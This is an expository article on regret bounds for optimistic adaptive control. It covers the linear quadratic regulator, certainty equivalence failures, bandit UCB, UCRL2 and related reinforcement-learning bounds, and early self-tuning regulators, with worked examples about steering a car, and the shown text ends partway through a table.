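# Optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear control systems: regret bounds and why they do not carry over to nonlinear dynamics

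## Unknown dynamics, regret and the optimistic rule

Control theory deals with steering systems that change over time, such as cars, aircraft or chemical plants. In the textbook problem, an engineer has an accurate model of the system and computes the best controller from it. In adaptive control, the learner has no such model and must learn how the system responds while steering it, so any mistakes made along the way count against its performance.

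Optimism in the face of uncertainty is one rule for doing this. The learner keeps every model that fits the data so far, picks the one that allows the lowest cost, and acts as if it were true. For linear systems with a quadratic cost, mathematicians have proved that the total extra cost of having to learn the system under this rule grows only about as fast as the square root of time. No such proof covers nonlinear systems in general. To see which steps of the linear proof fail for them, we need to go through the proof, starting with a few definitions.

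### State, input, noise and cost

A driver in an unfamiliar hire car is trying to stay in the middle of the lane. The state x is the car's distance from the centre line of the lane. The input u is the steering correction that the driver applies over the next second, and the noise w stands for gusts and bumps. A very simple model of the next state x' is

x' = ax + bu + w.

The number a determines what happens to a deviation the driver ignores. If a = 1, the car stays where it is. If a is below 1, ruts in the road guide it back, and if a is above 1, the slope of a cambered road carries it further out. The number b measures how strongly the car responds to the wheel. A realistic model would also track heading and speed, so x and u would become lists of numbers, and a and b matrices. The rule that produces x' from x, u and w is called the system's dynamics. The driver sees x and chooses u, but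 does not know a or b.

The cost per second is x² + u². Because of the squaring, small deviations add almost nothing and large ones add a great deal. The u² term discourages sharp steering.

### Regret

Someone who already knows the car will do better than someone who is still learning it. Regret measures this difference as the total cost a learner incurs beyond that of the best controller that knows the dynamics. It has two versions, and the choice between them matters later.

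On a single trajectory the system runs for T steps without a restart. Let c_t be the cost at step t, and J⋆ the long-run average cost per step of the best controller. Then

Regret(T) = Σ (c_t − J⋆), summed over t = 1, …, T.

A bad correction at step 50 leaves the car wherever step 51 has to begin.

In the episodic version, the learner runs N episodes of H steps each, all from the same starting state, so a mistake can raise the cost for at most H steps. Regret is the sum, over the N episodes, of each episode's actual cost minus the lowest expected cost of an episode. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, use this version for nonlinear dynamics that are a weighted sum of known features. They point out that much of the work on linear systems uses a single trajectory instead, and makes stronger stability assumptions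 to do so.

In either version, learning succeeds when regret grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of steps or episodes. On a single trajectory, regret divided by T, the average regret per step, then tends to zero. If regret is 10√T, the average is 1 after a hundred steps and 0.01 after a million. If regret grows linearly, the average stays at a fixed level above zero. *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems* (Abbasi-Yadkori, 2012) defines learning as sublinear regret. Under this definition, the learner does not have to find the true a and b, only to behave as well as someone who knows them.

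### The linear quadratic regulator

The car is a one-dimensional case of the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. In general the dynamics are x' = Ax + Bu + w and the cost per step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R are positive definite matrices that the learner knows. The best controller turns out to be a fixed linear rule, u = −Kx, and the matrix K is its gain. To find K, one first solves the Riccati equation for a matrix P:

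P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

and then sets K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

The quantity xᵀPx is the extra total cost to expect from starting at x rather than at zero. Noise also adds cost, because each disturbance pushes the system to a new state from which it must recover. The average cost of the best controller is J⋆ = tr(PW), where W is the covariance matrix of the noise and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Under the rule u = −Kx, the system follows x' = (A − BK)x + w, called the closed loop. It is stable when all eigenvalues of A − BK are smaller than 1 in size, which in one dimension means that a − bK lies strictly between −1 and 1. The system is stabilisable if some linear rule achieves this. *Optimism-Based Adaptive Regulation of Linear-Quadratic Systems* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2017) requires only that the system be stabilisable for the Riccati equation to have exactly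 one solution and for the linear rule to be optimal.

The car with a = b = 1 and cost x² + u² can serve as a worked example. Suppose that Px² is the price of state x. The driver should pick the u that minimises the present cost plus the price of where the car will be:

x² + u² + P(x + u)².

Setting the derivative in u to zero gives u + P(x + u) = 0, so u = −[P/(1 + P)]x and the gain is K = P/(1 + P). Putting this u back into the expression gives a total of x² + [P/(1 + P)]x². That total must equal Px², so

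P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² − P − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is the golden ratio, P = 1.618. The gain is K = 1.618/2.618 = 0.618, the closed loop is 1 − 0.618 = 0.382, and the average cost is 1.618σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The best driver therefore corrects about 62% of any deviation each second. A driver who corrected all of it (K = 1) would have an average cost of 2σ², and one who corrected nothing would drift ever further from the centre.

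McCausland solved the same problem for a drive with a known end in *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* (1972). Byström, Lystad and Nyman extended the method to other values of a and b in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (2010). With one step left, no correction is worth making, so P = 1 and K = 0. With two, three and four steps left, P is 3/2, 8/5 and 21/13, and K is 1/2, 3/5 and 8/13. By four steps from the end, P is within 0.003 of the golden ratio, its value for the endless drive.

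Even this ideal driver's regret is not zero on any particular day, because some days are gustier than others. Faradonbeh and colleagues proved that the regret of the best controller, divided by √T, tends to a normal distribution with mean zero. For the car with Gaussian noise of variance 1, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.65√T. Over 10,000 seconds, the expected total cost is 16,180, with a standard deviation of about 265. These fluctuations come from luck and average out over many drives. They are separate from the regret a learner adds by not knowing the dynamics.

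### Acting on the best estimate

The obvious way to learn, called certainty equivalence, is to estimate a and b from the data, compute the controller that would be best if the estimate were exact, apply it, and repeat. Abbasi-Yadkori traces the idea to Herbert Simon in 1956. It can fail even in a problem with no state. In Abbasi-Yadkori's example, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, one with a random loss and the other with a fixed loss somewhat higher than the random one's mean. The learner tries each once. If the random action does badly on that trial, the learner drops it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

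The driver's estimates can get stuck in the same way. Suppose that the true values are a = b = 1, but a noisy first minute has left the driver with the estimates a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. The Riccati equation for those estimates gives P = 1.667 and K = 0.5. The driver therefore expects x' = (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5)x + w = 0.5x + w. The real car follows x' = (1 − 0.5)x + w = 0.5x + w. The predicted dynamics match the real ones even though both estimates are wrong, so apart from the noise, nothing in later data will push the estimates towards the truth. The average cost stays at 1.667σ² per second instead of the optimal 1.618σ², and this 3% excess makes regret grow linearly.

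Because u is always exactly −0.5x, the data determine only a − 0.5b, so every pair (a, b) with a − 0.5b = 0.5 fits equally well.

One remedy is probing noise, a small random input that the learner adds to the control signal so that u is no longer determined by x alone and the learner can estimate a and b separately. For a driver who already uses the best gain, random steering of variance v adds 2.618v to the average cost, of which v comes from the steering and 1.618v from the deviations it causes. Probing at constant strength would therefore also lead to linear regret, so the noise has to fade at a suitable rate. Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* that probing is also undirected, because it keeps exciting the system in directions where good control already supplies the data.

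### The optimistic rule

The optimistic rule adds no noise. It uses a confidence set, a set of models consistent with the data that contains the true model with high probability. Let J(K, M) be the average cost of the controller with gain K if the model M were true. The learner finds the pair of controller and model in the confidence set with the lowest J(K, M), and applies that controller. Abbasi-Yadkori credits the principle to Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins in 1985. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) used it in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* to prove the first regret bound for LQR.

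The reason to expect anything from such a rule is a short inequality. Call the true model M⋆ and its best controller K⋆, so that J⋆ = J(K⋆, M⋆). Call the optimistic choice K̃ and M̃. If M⋆ is in the confidence set, then the pair (K⋆, M⋆) was one of the candidates in the search. The search returned the cheapest candidate, so

J(K̃, M̃) ≤ J(K⋆, M⋆) = J⋆.

The promised cost is at most the true optimum. Now subtract both sides from what the learner really pays. At every step c_t − J⋆ ≤ c_t − J̃_t, where J̃_t is the cost promised at that step, and adding up gives

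Regret(T) ≤ Σ (c_t − J̃_t).

Regret is at most the total gap between realised cost and promised cost. For episodes the same lines work with the expected cost of a whole drive in place of the average cost. Nothing in the derivation uses linearity, and Kakade and colleagues apply the same joint search to nonlinear dynamics. (They also have to assume that some procedure can carry the search out, since in general it is NP-hard.)

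The inequality replaces J⋆, which the learner cannot know, with a comparison of one controller's cost under two models. If the realised average cost matches the optimistic model's prediction, then it is no higher than J⋆ and the controller is already optimal. If it is higher than predicted, the real system must be behaving differently from the optimistic model. The learner can still be wrong, but whenever its error raises the cost above the prediction, it collects data that count against the model.

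In the car, take the driver who is stuck at K = 0.5. Every model on the line a − 0.5b = 0.5 agrees that K = 0.5 costs 1.667σ². For all but one of them some other gain would be cheaper. The exception is the model that the driver believes, a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, so certainty equivalence has settled on the most pessimistic model on the whole line. Suppose that the confidence set is the stretch of the line from that model to a = 1.2 and b = 1.4, with the truth in the middle. The optimistic choice is the far end:

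| Driver | Assumed a and b | Gain | Promised cost | Realised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the car | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.618 | 1.618σ² | 1.618σ² |
| Certainty equivalence, stuck | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.500 | 1.667σ² | 1.667σ² |
| Optimistic | 1.2 and 1.4 | 0.645 | 1.553σ² | 1.620σ² |

The optimistic driver's model predicts that about 30% of a deviation will remain after one second, but about 35% actually remains. With enough data, this discrepancy rules out the model. Until then, the driver's regret grows by only 0.002σ² per second.

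### What a proof must supply

The inequality does not show how fast regret grows. The gap between the optimistic model's predicted cost and the actual cost could stay large forever, or the actual cost could grow without bound before the learner has learnt anything. To prove sublinear regret from the inequality, one must also show that the confidence set shrinks, bound the cost error caused by model error, and show that the states stay bounded.

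For linear systems, the confidence set comes from least squares. Bartos and colleagues use a standard version, in which the permitted error in each direction depends on how much the states and inputs have varied in that direction so far. If they have varied enough over t steps, the error is of order 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors. If they have not, as along the stuck driver's line, the error does not shrink. When the predicted and actual costs at step t differ by about 1/√t, the differences over T steps add up to no more than 2√T, which explains the square root in the regret bounds. The set must also contain the true model at every step simultaneously, even though the data depend partly on the learner's own past choices.

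Bounding the cost error from the model error is difficult because the same model error can have a small or very large effect on cost. In one dimension the average cost of a gain K is (1 + K²)σ²/(1 − (a − bK)²). If an error in a moves the closed-loop coefficient a − bK from 0.38 to 0.42, the cost rises by 4%. If it moves the coefficient from 0.95 to 0.99, the cost rises nearly fivefold, and at 1 the cost is infinite. A proof therefore needs to guarantee that the controllers in use keep |a − bK| below 1 by some margin.

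The worst failures occur when the state does not stay bounded. Suppose that the driver estimates a = 2 and b = 0.5 from early data, which describes a car that veers off by itself and barely responds to the wheel. The optimal gain for such a car is about 3.08. On the real car the closed loop is then 1 − 3.08 = −2.08, so the car swings from side to side, and each swing is about twice as wide as the last. Ten seconds of this multiply a deviation by about 1,500 and the cost by more than two million. Good control afterwards cannot make up for that within a reasonable time. Cohen, Koren and Mansour (2019), in *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only $\sqrt{T}$ Regret*, rule this out by assuming that the initial controller is stabilising and requiring that successive controllers be compatible. Compatibility matters because, in more than one dimension, switching between two stabilising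 controllers can make the state grow. Restarts allow a weaker assumption. In their episodic setting, Kakade and colleagues require only that the total cost of a drive have a bounded second moment under every controller that the learner might try.

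## Optimism in bandits and in systems with finitely many states, 1985–2019

The first proofs about optimism were for bandit problems, which are named after the slot machine. These problems have no state, so a bad choice does harm only when it is made. Later work extended the proofs to systems with finitely many states. Most of this literature uses rewards, whereas control theory uses costs. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so the optimistic learner looks for the model with the highest achievable reward, and regret is the reward it misses.

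### Upper confidence bounds

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, asked how to sample one at a time from several populations with unknown distributions so that the expected total is as large as possible. In Robbins's first answer, from 1952, the learner takes the option with the better average so far, except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when it must take the option it has tried less often. Control engineers call this "certainty equivalence control with forcing", according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024). The average reward tends to the best possible, but the timing of the forced trials does not depend on the data.

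The optimistic alternative scores each option by the upper end of a confidence interval for its mean reward and takes the option with the highest score. Lai proved that rules of this kind are asymptotically optimal in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987). These early bounds required the learner to know the family of the reward distributions, as Chan explains in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2020). Agrawal's *Sample mean based index policies by O(log n) regret* (1995) constructs scores that use only each option's sample mean. Auer and colleagues analysed the upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, in 2002.

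Suppose that a commuter has two roads to choose from and counts the minutes saved against a fixed timetable. Traffic adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one minute. The old road has saved 2.0 minutes on average over 100 days, and the new road 1.5 minutes over 10 days. A commuter who goes by averages alone would drop the new road. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, give a confidence interval that fits this case. After n trials of one of two options, its true mean lies within

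c(n) = √[ ((1 + n)/n²) · (1 + 2 log(2√(1 + n)/δ)) ]

of its average. The probability that this ever fails, for either option on any day, is at most δ. With δ = 0.1 the scores are as follows.

| Road | Days tried | Average saved | c(n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 2.0 | 0.34 | 2.34 |
| New | 10 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 2.52 |
| New, five days later | 15 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 2.33 |

The optimistic commuter takes the new road. If that road keeps saving 1.5 minutes, its score drops below the old road's after five more days and the commuter switches back. If its true mean saving is 2.5 minutes and the first ten days were unlucky, the observed average will tend to rise and the commuter will stay.

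While the intervals hold, the better road's score is never below its true mean, so the commuter takes a road that is worse by Δ only while that road's c(n) is at least Δ/2. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use this to show that the commuter takes the worse road at most 3 + (16/Δ²) log(4/(Δδ)) times. For Δ = 0.5 that is 283 days and a loss of at most 142 minutes, over any number of years. The intervals have a 10% chance of failing, in which case regret can grow linearly. Setting δ = 1/T makes such failures rare enough that expected regret is of order log T.

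Lai and Robbins proved that this growth is unavoidable. If a rule does well for all possible true means, then in the long run it must take the worse option at least about (log T)/κ times, where κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily the two reward distributions can be told apart from data. For the two roads, κ is 0.125, so the lower bound is about 8 log T, or 74 days in 10,000.

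Logarithmic regret grows much more slowly than the √T of the linear control bounds, but the logarithmic bound assumes a fixed gap Δ. Detecting a gap Δ adds roughly (log T)/Δ to the regret, and ignoring it adds at most ΔT. The two are equal when Δ is √((log T)/T), where the regret is about √(T log T). A guarantee that covers every possible gap therefore grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Linear bandits and the log-determinant argument

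In a linear bandit, unlike in the commuter's problem so far, trying one action gives information about the others, because all actions share the same parameters. Each action is a vector X of d known numbers, such as a road's miles of motorway and number of traffic lights, and its reward is Y = Xᵀθ⋆ + η, where θ⋆ is an unknown vector and η is noise. Because trying one action gives information about the others, there can be infinitely many actions.

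Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues estimate θ⋆ by regularised least squares. After t trials, let

V_t = λI + Σ X_s X_sᵀ and θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ X_s Y_s, summed over s = 1, …, t,

where λ > 0 is a constant. The matrix V_t records how much the learner has tried in each direction. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate:

C_t = { θ : (θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t) ≤ β_t }.

The ellipsoid, like the least-squares set for LQR, is narrow in directions the learner has tried often. The learner picks the action and the θ in the ellipsoid that together give the highest predicted reward.

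The hard part is to choose β_t so that the ellipsoid contains θ⋆. The learner's actions depend on past noise, and several earlier authors made errors by overlooking this. The estimation error comes mainly from the accumulated noise Z_t = Σ η_s X_s. If the noise has scale σ (more exactly, if it is σ-sub-Gaussian), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once,

Z_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ Z_t ≤ 2σ² log( √(det V_t / det λI) / δ ).

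This is the self-normalised bound. The name refers to V_t, which measures the noise sum and comes from the same data. To prove it for σ = 1, fix a vector g and consider the quantity exp(gᵀZ_t − ½ Σ (gᵀX_s)²). It starts at 1, and each trial multiplies it by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. Its mean therefore never exceeds 1. Averaging over g drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance (λI)⁻¹ turns it into

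√(det λI / det V_t) · exp(½ Z_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ Z_t),

whose mean is also at most 1. By Markov's inequality this exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound. The argument also works at a random stopping time. Stopping at the first trial where the bound fails extends it to all trials without any loss. The ellipsoid then needs √β_t to be the square root of the right-hand side plus √λ·m, where m is a known limit on the length of θ⋆.

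To bound regret, let q_t = √(X_tᵀ V_{t−1}⁻¹ X_t), which measures the learner's uncertainty about the action it takes at trial t. Both θ⋆ and the optimistic choice lie in the ellipsoid, so the promised reward exceeds the true one by at most 2√β_{t−1}·q_t, and by optimism this also limits the regret of the trial. It remains to show that the q_t cannot stay large. Adding one trial changes the determinant of V by a simple factor:

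det V_t = det V_{t−1} · (1 + q_t²).

Multiplying over all trials, and using x ≤ 2 log(1 + x) for x between 0 and 1, gives

Σ min(1, q_t²) ≤ 2 log(det V_T / det λI) ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(λd)),

where L limits the length of the actions. In one dimension, with λ = 1 and X = 1 every time, the q_t² are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows like log T. In d dimensions, the total is at most about d times as large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the q_t over T trials is then at most of order √(dT log T). Since √β_T is itself of order √(d log T), regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

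The proof requires actions of bounded length and a reward linear in the unknown parameters, but it does not require θ̂_t to converge to θ⋆. The error can stay large forever in a direction where the learner never acts, without adding to the regret. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also show that the learner can keep the same action rule until det V_t has grown by a constant factor. It then recomputes the rule only about log T times, and the regret rises by little more than a constant factor. In one of their experiments this cut the computation by a factor of about 350. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), by the same three authors, presents the self-normalised bound separately, and Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári used the ellipsoid for LQR.

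### UCRL2 and the diameter

A bandit has no memory. In a finite Markov decision process, the system is in one of S states, the learner takes one of A actions (A is here a number, not the matrix of the linear model), and a table of probabilities p(s′|s, a) gives the next state s′. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, studied such systems on one unbroken trajectory, with rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, UCRL2, works in phases. (They call a phase an episode, although the system does not restart at its end.)

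At the start of a phase, the learner counts how often it has taken each action a in each state s, a number n(s, a), and how often each next state followed. The frequencies are its estimate p̂ of the transition table. The confidence set then contains every table whose row for (s, a) satisfies

Σ |p(s′|s, a) − p̂(s′|s, a)| ≤ √(14 S log(2At/δ) / n(s, a)), summed over s′,

with a similar interval for the mean reward. This is a cautious set. With three states, two actions and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 0.2 only after about 14,000 visits to the pair in a run of 20,000 steps.

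To plan optimistically, Jaksch and colleagues treat the choice of model as part of the action. In each state, the learner picks both an action and the most favourable row of probabilities that the set allows. Ordinary value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its successors, then solves both problems together. The best row is easy to find. Suppose a steering correction has led to the lane centre, the lane edge and the verge with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these states have values 10, 4 and 0, and the permitted deviation is 0.2. The optimistic row moves 0.1 of probability from the worst state to the best, giving 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expected value rises from 6.2 to 7.2. A full round of updates takes at most about S²A operations.

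The learner follows the resulting policy until its total number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled since the phase began, then starts a new phase. There are at most about SA log₂(8T/(SA)) phases, and no confidence interval becomes much out of date within a phase.

The regret bound contains a quantity that the bandit bounds do not have. The diameter D is the expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest policy for that purpose, for the pair of states where this takes longest. It limits the harm that a wrong model can do. No state can be worth more than D reward units less than another, because the learner could travel to the better one in D steps on average and miss at most one unit per step. An error in a row of probabilities therefore reduces the reward by at most about that error times D/2. Summing these errors over all visits gives, with probability at least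 1 − δ,

Regret(T) ≤ 34 · D S √(A T log(T/δ)).

For ten states, two actions, a diameter of ten and δ = 0.1, this bound falls below T, the largest possible regret, only after about 520 million steps. Like most such bounds, it describes how regret grows rather than how much regret to expect in practice.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT) on some system, provided that S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S and T is at least DSA. The system they construct consists of many copies of a two-state machine, with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Every action switches states with probability 4/D, except one action in one copy, which leaves the zero-reward state slightly more often. This difference is so small that an algorithm needs much of the run to find the action. The upper and lower bounds differ by a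 factor of √(DS), apart from constants and logarithms, and Jaksch and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound has the right exponents.

If no policy can reach some state, the diameter is infinite and the upper bound guarantees nothing. The algorithm itself also fails. Because the learner has never seen the state, its optimistic model assigns it the highest reward and a small positive chance of being reached from every other state. No amount of data rules out that chance, so the learner keeps planning for a state it cannot reach.

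### Restarts and sharper rates

When the learner acts in N episodes of H steps, each from a given starting state, the regret bounds no longer depend on the diameter, because a bad state can affect the learner only until the next restart. For N at least H²S³A and SA at least H, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a regret bound of order H√(SAN), up to logarithms, which matches the known lower bound.

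Their algorithm, UCBVI, computes values from the estimated table and adds a bonus to each state–action pair. In the simple version, the bonus is proportional to H/√n(s, a). Planning uses only one number computed from each row of the table, the expected value of the next state, so UCBVI needs a confidence interval for that number rather than for all S unknown entries in the row. This removes a factor of √S from UCRL2's regret bound. A refined bonus depends on the estimated variance of the next state's value. Over an episode, these variances add up to no more than the variance of the total reward, which removes a further factor of √H.

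Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, doubt that the analysis for episodes extends easily to a single unbroken trajectory. The learner and the best policy start every episode from the same states, but on an unbroken trajectory they may soon be in quite different states.

Planning stays manageable in either setting. For finite systems, Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) show in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a change of variables makes the episodic joint search over policies and models convex, even though the unknown transition probabilities multiply the unknown frequencies with which the policy visits each state. Ordinary dynamic programming with a suitable bonus gives the same solution. So in finite systems, an ordinary algorithm can replace the planning oracle that Kakade and colleagues had to assume for nonlinear dynamics.

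### Cutting a continuous space into a grid

These guarantees require finitely many states, bounded rewards and, when learning from a single trajectory, a way to reach every state from every other. A car on a real road meets none of these conditions because its position is continuous, the cost x² is unbounded, and it may be unable to return to the road from a ditch. Jaksch and colleagues note that their bound scales with the range of the rewards, so it becomes infinite when the cost is unbounded.

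An obvious repair is to confine the system to a bounded region, cap the cost and divide the region into cells. The state of an object moving through space has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity. Ten cells per axis make 10⁶ cells, and halving the cell width multiplies that number by 64. If the input has two dimensions with ten levels each, there are 100 actions and 10⁸ state–action pairs. A learner that makes 100 decisions a second would need more than eleven days to try each pair once, even if it could jump between them at will. The bound of Azar and colleagues falls below the trivial maximum NH only after 10⁸ episodes, and their condition on N requires 10²⁰·H² episodes.

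A fixed grid of coarse cells generally leads to linear regret, because two states in the same cell can have different futures and the error from treating them as one persists however much data is collected. The cells therefore have to shrink as data accumulate.

*Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (Yang, Ni and Wang, 2019) studies episodic systems without noise. It assumes only smoothness, meaning that nearby state–action pairs lead to nearby states and have similar values. Earlier work on continuous systems had required the probability distribution of the next state to change little, in total variation, between neighbouring pairs. Deterministic systems violate that condition because the total variation distance between two distinct next states is 1, the maximum, however close the states are. Yang and colleagues' algorithm gives an untried pair the highest value that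 its neighbours' values and the smoothness constant allow.

Let d be the dimension of state and input together, and imagine cells of width ε. The first visit to a cell can spoil one episode, at a cost of at most H. There are about ε⁻ᵈ cells. A later visit costs at most an amount proportional to ε, because the learner has already seen a point close by. Regret is therefore at most of order

H·ε⁻ᵈ + ε·N·H,

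and the best width, about N^(−1/(d+1)), gives a regret of order H·N^(d/(d+1)).

| Dimension d | Exponent of N | Extra episodes needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 times as many |
| 2 | 0.67 | 8 times |
| 4 | 0.80 | 32 times |
| 8 | 0.89 | 512 times |

The last row shows the object with six state dimensions and two input dimensions. Regret is still sublinear, but only barely. The relevant d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of sensor readings. For instance, camera images of a simple machine may vary in only a few ways.

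A better algorithm cannot avoid the effect of dimension either. Yang and colleagues hide the only reward at a random one of a set of well-separated state–action pairs, and prove that the regret is at least of order H times the number of pairs, or H·N if that is smaller. A similar calculation gives a lower bound when the reward is assumed only to be smooth. If episodes last one step and a small peak of reward is hidden in a random one of 2N cells that divide the space, smoothness limits the height of the peak to about the width of a cell, N^(−1/d). In N episodes the learner has at best an even chance of finding the peak, so the expected regret is at least of order N^((d−1)/d). Yang and colleagues state this exponent for their algorithm in their abstract, but their theorem proves a bound with the larger exponent d/(d+1). For d = 8 the two exponents are 0.875 and 0.889, and both tend to 1 as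 d grows. Noise increases the regret further, because the learner must visit each cell many times to recognise the peak.

Linear structure removes the problem in the same setting. If the values are linear in d known features, Yang and colleagues use a linear fit instead of the comparison with neighbours, and total regret is at most H·d for any number of episodes. The learner can be wrong only about a feature vector that is not a linear combination of those it has already seen, which can happen at most d times. Smoothness alone gives no such limit, and Yang and colleagues note that the eluder dimension, an existing measure of the number of such errors, can then be infinite.

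## Linear adaptive control before regret bounds, 1973–2006

Long before anyone proved regret bounds for LQR, control engineers asked whether the average cost per step of controlling an unknown linear system eventually falls to the optimum J⋆. Certainty equivalence achieves this for some cost functions but can fail for LQR. One remedy from the early 1980s was to prefer models with a low optimal cost, an early form of the optimistic rule.

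### The self-tuning regulator

Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, analysed a certainty-equivalent controller for systems with one input and one output. It fits a model by least squares and applies the minimum-variance regulator for that model, which minimises output variance without penalising control effort. A small process computer of the time could run it. They proved that if the estimates converge, the resulting control law is the one an engineer who knew the system would have computed. They found this somewhat surprising, because the least-squares estimate is biased. They did not prove that the estimates converge.

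In the car example, a wrong model can produce the right controller. If the cost is x² alone, the best gain is K = a/b, which brings the expected next deviation to zero. Suppose the true values are a = b = 1 and the estimates have settled at a = b = 0.6. The driver computes K = 1 and predicts that the closed-loop coefficient a − bK is 0, which is also its true value. Whenever this prediction of zero is correct, K equals a/b for the true a and b, so it is the best gain.

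The same reasoning applies to pole placement, a design method that sets a fixed target for the closed loop. Van Schuppen (1994) found that when the controller observes the full state, self-tuning holds for pole placement but not for linear quadratic control (LQR). In LQR, the target depends on the unknown dynamics. The best closed loop is 0.382 for a car with a = b = 1, but 0.5 for a car with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. A driver with the wrong model therefore aims for the wrong target, and reaching it does not reveal that the model is wrong.

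Later work on minimum-variance control removed the assumption that the estimates converge. According to Campi's *Achieving Optimality in Adaptive Control* (1997), Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines proved in 1981 that one minimum-variance controller reaches the optimal average cost, and Guo and Chen gave a complete analysis of a version of Åström and Wittenmark's regulator in 1991. According to Colin, Hjalmarsson and Bombois's *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization in some adaptive control* (2022), Lai and Wei showed in 1987 that the slowest possible growth in regret is of order log T and that a learner can reach it without probing noise.

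### Models that feedback cannot tell apart

Under a fixed gain K, the data follow x' = (A − BK)x + w, so they give no information about A and B beyond the matrix A − BK. For any matrix D of the same shape as B, the pair (A + DK, B + D) has the same closed loop, because the added DK terms cancel.

This happened to the stuck driver in the first section, who believes that a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 and keeps the gain K = 0.5. With noise of variance 1, the driver's expected regret is about 486 after 10,000 seconds and 48,600 after a million.

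Campi gives an example in which noise produces such a belief. The cost is (25/24)x² + u², the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the learner knows that a lies between 0 and 1 and that b = (8a − 3)/5. The true values are a = 0 and b = −0.6. The run starts with x = 1 and u = 0, so the next state is pure noise, and least squares picks the a closest to it. If the noise exceeds 1, which happens with probability about 16%, the estimate is a = b = 1. The optimal control for that model is u = −(5/8)x, and a − (5/8)b equals 3/8 for every candidate. All later data therefore fit every candidate equally well, and the estimate never changes. The long-run average cost is 5/3 per step, 60% more than the optimum of 25/24.

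A model is self-confirming if its own best gain gives the true system exactly the closed loop that the model predicts. To find all such models for the car, rewrite the formula for the best gain as

K = bP(a − bK).

Each gain K between 0 and 1 has one self-confirming model. The true closed loop is c = 1 − K, which gives P = (1 + K²)/(1 − c²), then b = K/(Pc), and then a = c + bK. For K = 0.4, the model is a = 0.747 and b = 0.368, with an average cost of 1.81. These models form a curve in the (a, b) plane. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2020), in *On adaptive Linear–Quadratic regulators*, prove that in any dimension the set of self-confirming models has zero volume, so a small random change to an estimate almost surely moves it out of the set.

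Only one point on the car's curve has the right gain. Putting K = 0.618 and c = 0.382 into the formulas returns the true values, a = b = 1. More generally, Polderman showed in 1986 that when the matrix A is invertible, only the true model both has the true system's best gain and correctly predicts the closed loop under it. A learner that computes its gain from a model therefore cannot settle on the best gain while its model is false. Sublinear regret, as defined earlier, does not require the learner to find A and B, but in LQR a learner that achieves it this way usually finds them.

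Faradonbeh and colleagues extend this result to matrices A that are not invertible. With n state variables and m inputs, the models that remain form a flat set of dimension (n − rank A)·m. For example, if the car has a = 0, the best gain is 0 and b could be anything.

### What a preference for low cost does

Suppose a learner has settled on the gain K and the self-confirming model M̂. Every model M with the same closed loop under K has the same cost under K, so J(K, M) = J(K, M̂). The optimal cost of M is therefore at most J(K, M̂), which is the optimal cost of M̂ because K is the best gain for M̂. So M̂ has the highest optimal cost among all the models that the learner cannot distinguish from its data, and the true system is one of these models. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, describe this as a natural tendency of least squares to return models whose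 optimal cost is too high. They conclude that an estimator should favor models with lower optimal cost.

The table lists some models on the stuck driver's line a − 0.5b = 0.5, again with noise of variance 1. The optimal cost P is the positive solution of the one-dimensional Riccati equation with unit cost weights, b²P² + (1 − a² − b²)P − 1 = 0. The last two columns show what happens if the driver applies each model's best gain to the real car.

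| a and b | Optimal cost if true | Best gain | Real closed loop | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and −0.5 | 1.052 | −0.104 | 1.104 | infinite |
| 0.5 and 0 | 1.333 | 0 | 1.000 | infinite |
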